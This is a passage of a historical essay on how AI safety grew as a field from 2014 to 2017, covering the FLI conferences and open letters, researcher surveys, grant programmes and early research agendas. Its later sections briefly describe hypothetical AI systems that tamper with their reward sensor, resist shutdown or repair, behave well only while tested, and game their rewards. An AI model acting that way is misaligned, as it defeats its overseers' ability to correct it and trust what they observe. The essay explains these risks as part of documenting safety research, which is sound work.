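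The signatories endorsed a broad programme. CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge, announced the letter with a list of challenges that included unemployment, legal responsibility for accidents with self-driving cars, and autonomous weapons. The technical challenges included making systems more transparent, easier to verify and harder to hack, and understanding logic and decision theory well enough to predict how a system would act. CRASSH added that human-level AI was still decades or possibly centuries away.

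Conn contrasts the signatures with the situation before the conference, when relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety. This comparison exaggerates the change, because signing a letter takes much less commitment than thinking about a problem. Hardly anybody opposes AI that works reliably and does good, so even a researcher who considered superintelligence a fantasy could sign sincerely. Eighty experts are also unlikely to have reversed their opinions about their own field in four days. Most of them probably found little in the letter to object to or arrived with some sympathy, since they had accepted an invitation to a conference on the subject.

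Most of the later signers were not in San Juan, so the private conversations there cannot explain their signatures. They may have signed because of the names already on the list, or because they had seen the statement in the news and it was mild enough to agree with.

CRASSH also said this was happening now because AI had started to make rapid progress on problems such as image and speech recognition, so effects on society that had seemed far away looked pressing. Like Selman's recollections about machine perception, this is slight evidence that technical progress made the letter possible. The evidence is stronger because CSER was also based at Cambridge and had helped run the conference, so the announcement might have been expected to give the organisers more of the credit, but weaker because anyone publicising a letter about AI has a good reason to stress how fast AI is moving.

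FLI spent the rest of 2015 taking the subject to researchers who had missed the conference. Russell spoke to about 500 people at AAAI's annual meeting in January, and FLI ran a stand at a large machine learning conference in July and helped with a symposium at another in December. FLI also published a second open letter in July, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Conn reports that more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers and over 17,000 other people had signed it by the end of the year. The signatories included Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook, who played down the risk from superintelligence.

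Two years later, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that tens of thousands of people had supported the two letters. Belfield gives a total of just over 8,000 for the first, so most of these people must have signed the second, on weapons. AI researchers were evidently willing to sign a public warning when the danger was concrete. A general dislike of speaking out therefore does not adequately explain their earlier silence about advanced AI, although the January letter may have made the second one easier to sign.

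### Asilomar, January 2017

The second conference took place at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists more than 150 attendees, nearly twice as many as in San Juan. All seven members of the scientific committee had also served on the first conference's committee. Tallinn, Musk and Open Philanthropy were among the sponsors. Researchers with FLI grants presented their work at a two-day workshop beforehand.

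This time the organisers also attracted some prominent sceptics. LeCun gave a talk, as did Yoshua Bengio, another leader of deep learning, and Ng joined a panel on automation. None of the three is in the group photograph from San Juan. FLI also loosened its rules on reporting. It published videos of talks and panels if the speakers agreed, but still discouraged participants from reporting who had said what.

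The blogger Scott Alexander, who had almost no programming experience, was one of the guests. In Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), he describes the conference as a highly successful effort to make AI safety a normal subject. He thought the mixed programme let researchers tell their friends that they had come to hear about jobs, biased algorithms or autonomous weapons, and then stay for the afternoon on superintelligence.

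The participants also produced a list of 23 principles for AI. Alexander considered most of them platitudes, such as the idea that everybody should share the benefits, but he heard that the lunchtime debate over the wording had become heated at some tables while people at others rolled their eyes. Over 1,500 people had signed the list by the end of the month, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), and Belfield later said that the signatories included several thousand AI researchers. Over a dozen other groups later issued their own principles. As with the 2015 letter, someone could support nearly all of the 23 principles without worrying much about superintelligence.

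### Private interest and public silence

One of the best-received talks at Asilomar was about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety research. In Alexander's account on Slate Star Codex, the speaker mentioned a postdoc who had studied the subject in secret because he was afraid of what his professor would think. The postdoc later learned that the professor was secretly researching it too.

If there were many such people, the field could have stayed small despite their interest. Each of them would expect ridicule and keep quiet, and the silence would make ridicule seem more likely. Telling people one at a time that they have allies would help only a little, because the professor who finds out about his postdoc still does not know what the rest of his department thinks. They lack common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows that the others are interested, knows that the others know it, and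 so on. Applause in a full lecture hall can create it, because everyone hears it and can see that everyone else does too.

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a simple model of situations like this. Each person has a threshold, the number of people who must already be acting before they join in. Suppose that 100 researchers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, and that acting means speaking openly about AI safety. The researcher with threshold 0 speaks first. The one with threshold 1 then joins in, followed by the one with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are speaking.

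If the researcher with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, and all the other thresholds stayed the same, the researcher with threshold 0 would still speak, but nobody would be willing to be second, so the process would stop there. Let F(n) be the number of people with a threshold of n or less. When n people have spoken, F(n) people are willing to speak, and the process stops as soon as F(n) = n. In the original group F(n) is always n + 1 until everybody has joined, but in the altered group F(1) = 1.

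The average threshold is 49.5 in the original group and 49.51 in the altered one, so a survey of attitudes would show almost no difference between them. Yet 100 people speak in the original group and only one in the altered group. If AI researchers were at all like this, we can infer little from their silence before 2014 about how many were interested.

A conference could have had a large effect on the altered group by persuading one more person to speak. Once two people were speaking, those with a threshold of 2 would join them, and everyone else would follow in turn. But progress in AI could have had the same effect by making the subject seem less ridiculous. If it lowered one researcher's threshold from 2 back to 1, all 100 would speak without any conference. The model explains how a small push could have started the growth, but it is consistent with both the coordination and tractability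 explanations.

A mistaken impression would have the same effect. Suppose one person has spoken but everybody leaves the conference thinking that two have. The two researchers with a threshold of 2 then speak up, which brings the true number to three. The researcher with a threshold of 3 joins them, and the process continues until everyone is speaking. Alexander suspected that something similar happened at Asilomar. He wrote that the conference had created common knowledge that everyone valued alignment research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

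A cascade like this could also make AI safety respectable without persuading anyone that it matters. In the original group, the researcher with threshold 99 speaks up only because everyone else has, and may think as little of the subject as before.

The story about the postdoc is weak evidence that secret interest was common. Readers got it secondhand, from a speaker who wanted the taboo gone and had every reason to pick a striking example. Alexander's doubt about the agreement deserves more weight. He enjoyed the conference and thanked FLI for inviting him, so he had no obvious motive to suggest that his hosts had created an illusion.

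### What researchers said in confidence

If fear of ridicule was keeping researchers quiet, a confidential survey should show more support than they expressed in public. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues report a survey from May and June 2016, between the two conferences and soon after AlphaGo's victory. They contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, without revealing the topic in the invitation, and 352 (21%) replied. Of the respondents asked about research on minimising the risks of AI, 48% wanted society to give it more priority and 12% wanted less.

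The survey also included an excerpt from Russell's argument about highly advanced AI. About 70% of respondents thought he had identified a problem of at least moderate importance, and only 11% said it was not a real problem. But 63% considered work on it at that time less valuable than work on other problems in the field, and only about 8% considered it more valuable. Only a third expected Russell's problem to be harder than others, so difficulty does not seem to have been the main objection.

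Most researchers accepted that there was a problem but did not want to make it a priority, which does not fit the picture of a profession full of secret believers. Still, the field was tiny and needed very few recruits. If the 8% held for everyone whom Grace and colleagues contacted, about 140 of them thought Russell's problem was a better use of their time than the alternatives. At the end of that year, the main safety groups employed about a dozen technical researchers between them. Some people were evidently available, though we can't tell from the survey whether ridicule, a lack of jobs or attachment to their existing work kept them away.

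The respondents were also somewhat junior. They had been in the field for an average of 8.6 years, compared with 11.1 years for a sample of non-respondents, and had fewer citations. Grace and colleagues call these differences small, but senior researchers have more influence over which ideas a department finds ridiculous. FLI, FHI and Open Philanthropy all supported the survey. Researchers were not asked about priorities before 2016, so there is no earlier figure to show what they thought before the Puerto Rico conference.

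Support was higher three years later. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed authors from the same two conferences in autumn 2019, including some who had taken part in 2016. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 (17%) gave at least partial answers. The survey found that 68% wanted AI safety to have more priority. AI Impacts, which runs the survey series that began in 2016, found 69% in favour in 2022 and 70% in 2023, with response rates of 17% and 15%.

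The rise of 20 percentage points between 2016 and 2019 is too large to be sampling error, but response rates were so low that most of it could in principle have come from differences in who replied. If everyone who replied had answered the question, supporters would have made up about 10% of all the people contacted in 2016 and about 12% in 2019. The later survey also defined AI safety broadly. Its respondents gave high ratings to preventing failures of critical systems and making self-driving cars safe, and they considered aligning AI with human values less important than the American public did.

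The latest AI Impacts survey came out in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited replied, a response rate of 10%, and that the analysis used 1,580 of those replies. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal from which AI Impacts drew its list of invitees.

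In the 2016 edition of this survey, researchers gave an even chance that by 2061 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date moved only to 2059 in the 2022 survey, then to 2047 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and to 2042 in late 2024. The median respondent in 2016 gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. On a slightly different question, which also covered a permanent and severe loss of human power, the median was still 5% in 2023 and rose to 10% in 2024.

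Between 2016 and 2019, researchers became much more willing to support safety research, but their forecasts about AI hardly changed until language models improved. This is roughly what one would expect if the subject had become more respectable and few people had changed their minds about the danger. It does not show that the conferences made the subject respectable, because by 2019 researchers had also seen AlphaGo, several years of failures in deployed systems and a growing number of papers on safety.

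David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher who has warned colleagues about the risk for more than twelve years, describes this change in a series of posts called *Diary of a "Doomer"*. By 2016, he recalls, other researchers had mostly stopped mocking him and treated safety as one more speciality. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and tell him about their own work in computer vision. Even Bengio, whose view had softened, thought it was enough for a few people to study the problem while the rest dealt with more urgent ones.

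Although campaigners like Krueger tend to feel ignored, his memory of polite indifference matches the confidential answers from 2016, when most respondents accepted Russell's problem but ranked other work above it. He credits much of the new legitimacy to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the first safety workshop at a top machine learning conference, both in 2016, rather than to the gatherings in Puerto Rico and Asilomar.

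The conferences probably changed what researchers were willing to say more than what they believed. Before Puerto Rico, a student who wanted to study the control of advanced AI could point to some celebrities, a philosopher and Russell. Afterwards she could also point to an open letter signed by leading figures in her own field, more than a year before AlphaGo's victory or *Concrete Problems*. That would have helped if she feared ridicule, but she would still have needed funding.

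## Grants and the reasons funders gave, 2015 to 2017

After Puerto Rico, two donors paid for much of the new university research on AI safety. One was Elon Musk, who gave $10m through FLI. The other was Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky ran and which mainly distributed the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy published long explanations of its decisions, so we can check how far it relied on the people who were organising the field.

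### Spending from 2014 to 2017

Farquhar estimated the yearly spending of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. The growth rates below are calculated from his totals.

| Year | Spending | Growth | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | | FHI and MIRI do almost all the work |
| 2015 | $3.28m | 87% | MIRI grows and the first company researchers get involved |
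| 2016 | $6.56m | 100% | FLI's grantees start work and companies spend more |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5m | 60% | New university centres start hiring |

Farquhar called the 2017 figure a very loose guess. It depends on how quickly the new centres could hire, and it leaves out both a planned centre under Yoshua Bengio and FLI's next round of grants. More than a tenth of it might belong to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills.

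The series also favours the coordination explanation because of how Farquhar chose what to count. He included projects that described themselves as AI safety, or that people in the field pointed out to him. Suppose two researchers started making neural networks more reliable in 2015. One had attended the Puerto Rico conference and called her work AI safety, while the other had never heard the term. Only the first would appear in the series. If a third researcher adopted the label without changing her work, recorded spending would rise without any new research.

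Several key researchers left MIRI, FHI and FLI for better-paid jobs at DeepMind and OpenAI, which also inflates the spending totals. If three of them had each cost $30,000 a year before moving, employing them for a full year at Farquhar's company rate of $300,000 would add $810,000 to the total, about a quarter of the increase in 2016. Most of DeepMind's new staff arrived at the end of 2016, so much of this effect would have appeared in 2017. Farquhar allowed that a researcher might conceivably be ten times as valuable at DeepMind as elsewhere, in which case the higher cost would reflect a real gain.

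He also had to guess when FLI's grantees spent their money, because universities often take months to process a grant. He assumed they spent nothing in 2015, 37% of it in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. If we apply those percentages to the $7m that FLI planned to award, the grantees spent about $2.6m in 2016. Without that money, total spending would have grown by 21% that year instead of 100%.

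This calculation probably overstates the grants' effect. Some funded work on jobs and autonomous weapons, which Farquhar's definition would largely exclude, and some grantees would have found money elsewhere. Still, it shows how much of the growth in 2016 could have come from a single grant programme. The 87% growth in 2015 needs a different explanation, since on Farquhar's assumption none of FLI's money had yet reached the researchers.

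### The Future of Life Institute's grant round

Musk said at the time that he was giving the money because of the open letter. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". If that was his reason, the organisers' letter led directly to the largest donation the field had received. But the quotation comes from FLI's own announcement, and Musk had been warning about AI since the previous August. He might have given the money anyway, though perhaps later or to somebody else.

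FLI based its call for proposals on the research priorities that went with the letter, so the call covered employment and the law on accidents as well as computer science. The technical topics included verification (proving that a system meets its specification) and validity (making sure that a system that meets its specification does not behave in unwanted ways).

Kumar reports nearly 300 applicants, while the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) reports over 300. On 1 July 2015 FLI announced 37 winning teams, about one applicant in eight, and planned to give them a total of about $7m. Musk provided $6m of this and Open Philanthropy $1,186,000. FLI's later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5m, perhaps because some teams received less than planned. The largest award listed in FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* was $1.5m for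 a strategy centre under Bostrom, about a fifth of the round.

Open Philanthropy helped choose the winners as well as fund them. Howie Lempel, one of its programme officers, read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, a machine learning researcher at Baidu who advised the organisation. They concluded that $6m would leave promising proposals without funding. In May they told FLI to expect at least another $1m. *Future of Life Institute*, a record from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, dates the award to August.

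FLI had to spend Musk's donation evenly, at $2m a year for three years, so funding one-year or two-year projects would leave money unused in later years. Open Philanthropy's contribution did not have this restriction, and Open Philanthropy reports that many applicants also agreed to spread their budgets over a longer period.

According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*, Amodei argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten of them did, and four received grants. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that the ten would have been eliminated without his support. About eight of the 37 winners were below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, although FLI might have funded some of them anyway by giving others less.

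The individual grants were small. Many projects received an average of about $60,000 a year for three years, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost. FLI had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly because the proposals were long and the budgets small.

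### Existing demand or relabelled work

The applicants asked for nearly $100m in total, about 57 times what Farquhar estimates the field spent in 2014. Academics apply for whatever grants they can plausibly win, and this call covered both employment and the law on accidents, so many applicants may have had no particular interest in dangerous AI. The requests are therefore not clear evidence that hundreds of researchers had wanted to work on AI safety and lacked only money.

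The small budgets are some evidence that the interest was real, since a researcher who only wanted money could usually have got more elsewhere for the effort of a long application. The evidence would be stronger if applicants had known from the start how small the grants would be, but FLI gave its budget advice to finalists, who had already applied.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy reviewed the winning projects, but not in depth. It did not categorize every project, and some may fit more than one of the categories below.

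| Projects | Number | Open Philanthropy's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 | Among the best results of the round |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Unlikely to have happened without the round |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Some would probably have happened anyway |
| People and groups in effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
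| CFAR and its summer school | 2 | Likely to be valuable |

Open Philanthropy identified nine projects, about a quarter of the total, as both promising and unlikely to have happened without the grant round. The number that depended on the round may be higher, because the review does not cover what would have happened to the four best projects without it. The grants to the eight projects in effective altruism may mostly have kept existing work going, as appears to be the case for AI Impacts. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reports that FLI's $49,310 and a smaller grant from FHI would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016.

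Open Philanthropy also said it had become somewhat more worried about proposals that were nominally about safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. This admission is fairly credible because Open Philanthropy had helped fund the proposals, and Daniel Dewey, who made many of the judgements in the review, had helped FLI run the round and so had a reason to think well of it.

Researchers could have written many of the winning proposals in 2009. Alex Aiken planned to build software that would prove its own probability calculations correct. Stefano Ermon wanted guarantees on the accuracy of similar calculations. Owain Evans proposed to infer people's preferences from their choices even when they procrastinate or act on impulse, which extended a method in use since about 2000. Another team planned to write software to study the self-reference problems behind MIRI's Löbian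 obstacle. A less typical proposal, on teaching planning systems to avoid harmful side effects, mentioned the recent success of programs at Atari games.

This suggests that researchers already had plenty of usable methods but lacked money or a respectable reason to apply them to AI safety. But relabelled work would look much the same. A specialist in program verification who wins a safety grant to do program verification will propose older methods whether she has taken up a new problem or renamed an old one. To tell which, we would have to compare each proposal with what the applicant had published before 2015.

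Open Philanthropy noticed that deep learning was under-represented among the winners, which counts against the view that deep learning made the field possible. If new systems had drawn researchers in, more of them should have proposed to study those systems. But the withdrawals may have distorted the selection, because deep learning researchers had well-paid alternatives and were probably among the least likely to put up with a long application for a small grant.

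By FLI's count, its grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or joined 87 workshops by early 2017. The letter also had some influence on government funding. A programme director at the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic computer science, contacted Stuart Russell partly because of it. Russell then argued for including some language similar to FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy thought FLI's grant round might also have encouraged a military research programme on AI systems that explain their decisions, but it had no specific evidence of a connection.

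### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky's decision to prioritize AI safety is a useful test of the explanations because in 2012 he had publicly rejected the case for funding it. He later described the change in a long personal document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

In 2012 he assumed that AI experts ignored the Singularity Institute because they had strong arguments against it. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know more people who worked on machine learning. From them he gathered that most of their colleagues had no concrete reasons for dismissing the risk. Some were not interested, and others were reluctant to discuss it because they might look unserious.

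Open Philanthropy started a brief investigation in January 2014 and spoke that spring to Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich. In June Karnofsky wrote that he suspected researchers were inactive even though action might help, rather than because they had good reason to be confident. He wrote this a month before *Superintelligence* came out and half a year before the Puerto Rico conference, so neither can have started his change of mind.

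Holden Karnofsky learned more from the reaction to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* than from its arguments. He had skimmed the book before publication and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, but more clearly and carefully, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed with its central concern, public figures praised it, and the criticisms Karnofsky read did not persuade him.

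Open Philanthropy paused its investigation when it heard about the Puerto Rico conference. Karnofsky thought the open letter was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom, but reports from the meeting convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. A sceptic might have been more cautious, since the organisers had chosen the guests and several prominent doubters were not there. Open Philanthropy also looked for objections elsewhere, including in an online debate among Bostrom's critics, and found most of them unconvincing.

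Progress in AI also affected his view of the danger. In 2012 he had hoped that people would build AI systems as tools they could inspect and understand. The success of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools. Deep learning systems also seemed very hard to inspect. He lists these changes among the less important influences on him, below the reception of the book and the conference.

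By early 2015 Karnofsky accepted that the risk was real, but it was still unclear whether Open Philanthropy should spend money on it. Open Philanthropy judges causes by how important they are, how much useful work is possible and how neglected they are. The last criterion gave it a reason to avoid popular causes. Public attention had helped convince Karnofsky that the risk was serious, but Musk's gift and the surrounding publicity also made him worry that AI safety no longer needed his money. A simple version of the salience explanation is therefore unlikely for Open Philanthropy.

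### Tractability and the people who vouched for it

In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject would be a major priority for the year. His biggest reservation had long been tractability. AI powerful enough to transform society might be more than a century away, and he had argued that researchers would have to start again if it used completely different methods.

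He gave two reasons for changing his mind. He now saw at least a 10% chance that such AI would arrive within 20 years, and the methods of the time were more likely to be relevant if it came that soon. Discussing open technical problems with more people had also persuaded him that there was plenty of worthwhile research to do, regardless of when powerful AI arrived.

One of his examples starts from DeepMind's Atari player, which learns to choose the moves that produce a high score. A much more capable system of this kind might find that it could get the highest possible reward by tampering with the sensor that records it. It would then have a reason to stop people from shutting it down or repairing the sensor. The system might behave well in every test done before it was capable enough to carry out this plan. Researchers could already try to design systems that pursue a goal in the world instead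 of the signal meant to measure it.

Almost a year earlier, Open Philanthropy had investigated whether anyone could make progress. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) dates that investigation to August 2015. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives three main pieces of evidence that research was worthwhile: many machine learning researchers had recommended it in the open letter, FLI had received over 300 applications, and Open Philanthropy's main advisers on the subject, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, found it plausible that success on some of the problems would reduce the risk.

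Two of those three pieces of evidence existed because FLI had organised a conference and a grant round, so a funder who used them to judge the problem tractable was also responding to coordination. Open Philanthropy said it was unsure how many of the letter's signatories believed that losing control of advanced AI was a problem worth researching.

The advisers were already close to the organisers too. Amodei and Steinhardt had joined Karnofsky to discuss strategy with MIRI in 2013. Dewey, who surveyed the field for Open Philanthropy in 2015 and then joined its staff, had worked at FHI and FLI and been a research associate at MIRI. Karnofsky also shared a house with his colleague Nick Beckstead, who had come from FHI. Karnofsky described his changing social circle as a relatively minor influence, but admitted that he risked being in an "echo chamber".

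In early 2016 Open Philanthropy asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers it did not know well, and tried especially hard to find sceptics. It had held 25 of them by the time Karnofsky announced his decision, about three-quarters with tenure-track academics or senior company researchers. He met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, but most of the people he spoke to had thought little about the subject, and a few well-known researchers who were probably sceptical declined to talk. The conversations made Open Philanthropy only slightly more positive about the cause, so something else probably overcame his doubts about tractability.

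Karnofsky's doubts seem to have faded mainly because of people he already knew, but the tractability was real. In 2012 he had known plenty of people who worried about AI, but they had little to show him except theory and mathematics that he did not find convincing. By 2016 the same network included Amodei and Steinhardt, active machine learning researchers who recommended problems their colleagues would have recognised, such as building systems that can detect when they are likely to be wrong or that cope better when conditions change.

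*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and Steinhardt co-wrote, came out after the May announcement, and Karnofsky added a link to it on 24 June. The published paper therefore cannot explain his decision, but he may well have heard many of its ideas from the authors while they were working on it.

Karnofsky also gave a reason for funding research that might fail. Even if the first projects were useless, they could train people who would be needed later, and it would be hard to build such a community without concrete problems to work on. This is similar to the invented example with eight units, where most of the growth required both coordination and tractability. It also means that Karnofsky did not need to be sure the problems were solvable, only that they could attract and train capable people.

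In September, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) gave more prominence to the missing experts than to tractability. This account is compatible with the May post if the experts' silence had made Karnofsky doubt the danger and the lack of workable problems had made him doubt that he could help. But a historian who had only one of the two would probably misjudge the role of tractability, overestimating it from the May post or underestimating it from the September summary.

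### The larger grants

In March 2016, Open Philanthropy gave FLI $100,000 for general support, according to Good Ventures. Later that year it gave $5.5m to help launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, under Russell. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 article on philanthropy, describes this as Open Philanthropy's biggest grant to the field so far and names FLI and the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, as other funders.

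Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and another $3.75m over three years in 2017. Its technical advisers were mostly unimpressed by MIRI's research at the time of the 2016 grant, but it made the grant partly because it thought there was a reasonable chance that the advisers were wrong. A belief that MIRI's problems were tractable therefore does not easily explain the 2016 grant.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded $30m over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. The grant was almost three times Farquhar's forecast for the whole field that year, and its effect on the trend depends on how we count it.

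| Treatment of the OpenAI grant | 2017 total | Growth on 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out, as in Farquhar's earlier forecast | $10.5m | 60% |
| Add one year's share, $10m | $20.5m | 213% |
| Add the full award, $30m | $40.5m | 517% |

Counting the full award in 2017 would also show a steep fall in 2018, even if OpenAI spent the money at a constant rate. Most of the money probably did not pay for safety research at first. At the end of 2016, OpenAI had the equivalent of at most one and a half safety researchers, who would cost about $450,000 a year at Farquhar's rate. Open Philanthropy said it expected to benefit mainly from a partnership with OpenAI, and Karnofsky took a seat on its board. The grant bought influence over a company-like laboratory, so it fits poorly into a series meant to measure research.

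A 2026 dataset on AI safety funding gives Open Philanthropy's total for 2016 as $6.56m, exactly what Farquhar estimated the entire field spent that year. Open Philanthropy's awards to Berkeley, MIRI and FLI add up to about $6.1m, so a total of $6.56m is possible if it also made some smaller grants. But that would be a total of awards, not spending, because the Berkeley award was meant to last five years and little of it can have been spent by December 2016. The match may be a coincidence, or somebody may have copied Farquhar's figure into the wrong column. Adding up the entries in Open Philanthropy's grants database would settle which, and until someone does, neither figure can be used to confirm the other.

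### Whether donors created the field's authority

Some critics accept that organisers and donors built the field and see this as a reason to distrust it. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues describe AI safety as a community whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. They argue that members meet the same ideas in the community's online forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research and prize competitions, then carry them into universities, companies and government. Much of the activity they describe came after 2017, so their study is better evidence of how the community maintained its influence than of how it gained it.

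The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that a group of overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and a concern for the very distant future, inspired both the effort to build human-level AI and the field that warns about it. They trace these ideologies to the eugenics movement and point out that a few very rich people have funded many of the organisations involved. They think developers should build systems that have well-defined purposes and that people can properly test, and that funding work on speculative dangers draws attention away from people whom AI already harms.

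Open Philanthropy's own documents support part of this criticism. Karnofsky concluded that no established discipline had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought more about the risks than Bostrom or MIRI's staff. He also wrote that one of the best things a philanthropist can do is help communities that share their values grow, and that he was most likely to find such a community in effective altruism. So Open Philanthropy first decided who came closest to being an expert, partly on the advice of people in the same network, and then paid for some of those near-experts to become more established.

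Some funders and recipients had close personal connections. When Open Philanthropy announced the OpenAI grant, it disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Steinhardt, another adviser, had been the named recipient of $88,050 for a summer school in the FLI round that Open Philanthropy helped to fund. Open Philanthropy made these connections public, and they do not show that the grants were bad, but they make it harder to treat the grants as independent judgements that the work was promising.

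Defenders of the field can fairly reply that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true, so even a correct history of transhumanism would be little evidence about whether a capable AI might resist being switched off. They can also point out that Russell and Dietterich owed their reputations to ordinary AI research rather than to donors. Open Philanthropy says it would not have joined FLI's round if non-technical staff had been choosing the winners, and an expert panel rejected some of the proposals Amodei supported. In the 2016 survey of machine learning authors, most respondents took Russell's problem seriously, and very few of them can have depended on these donors.

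The criticism is strongest when it concerns which problems received attention. Donors could make one subject easier to study than another, even though they could not make machine learning researchers believe something they found absurd. If a graduate student was equally interested in superintelligence and in biased hiring software, a grant for the first might lead her to build her career on it. To test this properly, we would need to know what the grantees would have worked on otherwise, and how much money was available to researchers studying other harms.

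Critics and organisers agree that a small network had a large effect, but their agreement isn't strong evidence because both have a reason to exaggerate. Organisers want credit for the field, and critics want to show that a few donors captured it. Open Philanthropy was more modest about its part in the 2015 round. It thought its money had added relatively little to the general benefits, such as the papers and workshops, because FLI would have gone ahead without it.

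## Research problems and company safety teams, 2014 to 2017

In 2014, a machine learning researcher who wanted to work on the safety of advanced AI could find only one detailed technical agenda, which was mostly mathematics. By the end of 2017, she could train a simulated robot using people's judgements, study a game-playing program that exploited its own scoring system, or run a new algorithm through a set of safety tests. Some of this work depended on deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error. Computer scientists had most of what they needed for the rest by 2009.

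### Two agendas

In MIRI's research agenda of December 2014, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein started from an agent much more intelligent than people and asked what theory its designers would need. They asked how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, how confident it should be in a mathematical statement it has not had time to prove, and how its designers could make it accept correction when its goals give it a reason to resist. Researchers made progress by finding good definitions or proving theorems. They had no system to train or error rate to reduce, so machine learning researchers could not easily tell important results from irrelevant ones.

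In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues started from ordinary machine learning. They thought talk of superintelligence made the discussion needlessly speculative. They wrote only about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot. Its designers might give it the wrong objective, or know the right one but be unable to check it often enough. Even with the right objective, the robot might do damage while learning or after learning from the wrong data.

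| Problem | How the cleaning robot might fail | What a researcher could measure | Earlier research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route | How many obstacles an agent breaks on new courses when nobody has told it to avoid them | Little |
| Reward hacking | It gets a reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes | The gap between the reward an agent collects and what it has achieved | Mostly theory |
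| Scalable oversight | It throws away a phone because nobody has time to check every decision | How much more slowly an agent learns if it sees its reward in only 10% of attempts | Some |
| Safe exploration | It tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket | How often an agent causes a predictable disaster while learning | A lot |
| Distributional shift | It uses harsh factory cleaners in an office | Whether a speech system becomes less confident when the recordings get noisier | A lot |

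A problem that researchers could measure could still be hard to solve. A designer could penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but she could not list everything else it might break. She could penalise any change to the room, but then the robot would also try to stop other people from changing things. She could compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is not always safe, for example when the robot is already carrying a heavy box. Still, a student could test a proposal by building a room full of vases and counting the broken ones, whereas people could argue for years about whether a proposal helped with MIRI's problems.

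According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), the original list of problems drew on 170 papers, which means that much of the relevant research already existed. Amodei and colleagues thought the problems were becoming more important because reinforcement learning was improving, agents and their environments were getting more complex, and people were giving AI systems more control. An agent has to be fairly capable before it can find a dangerous way to cheat, which they suggest may explain why so few people had studied cheating.

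This is the tractability explanation, from people who helped the field grow. But they were writing for machine learning researchers, so they had a good reason to emphasize machine learning rather than their conversations with MIRI and Open Philanthropy.

MIRI's second agenda, published in July 2016, is stronger evidence. It covered advanced machine learning systems, including side effects and the oversight of capable agents. MIRI already had its own research problems, staff and donors, so it had little to gain from imitating a fashionable paper unless it thought machine learning had become more relevant.

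### Work that did not need deep learning

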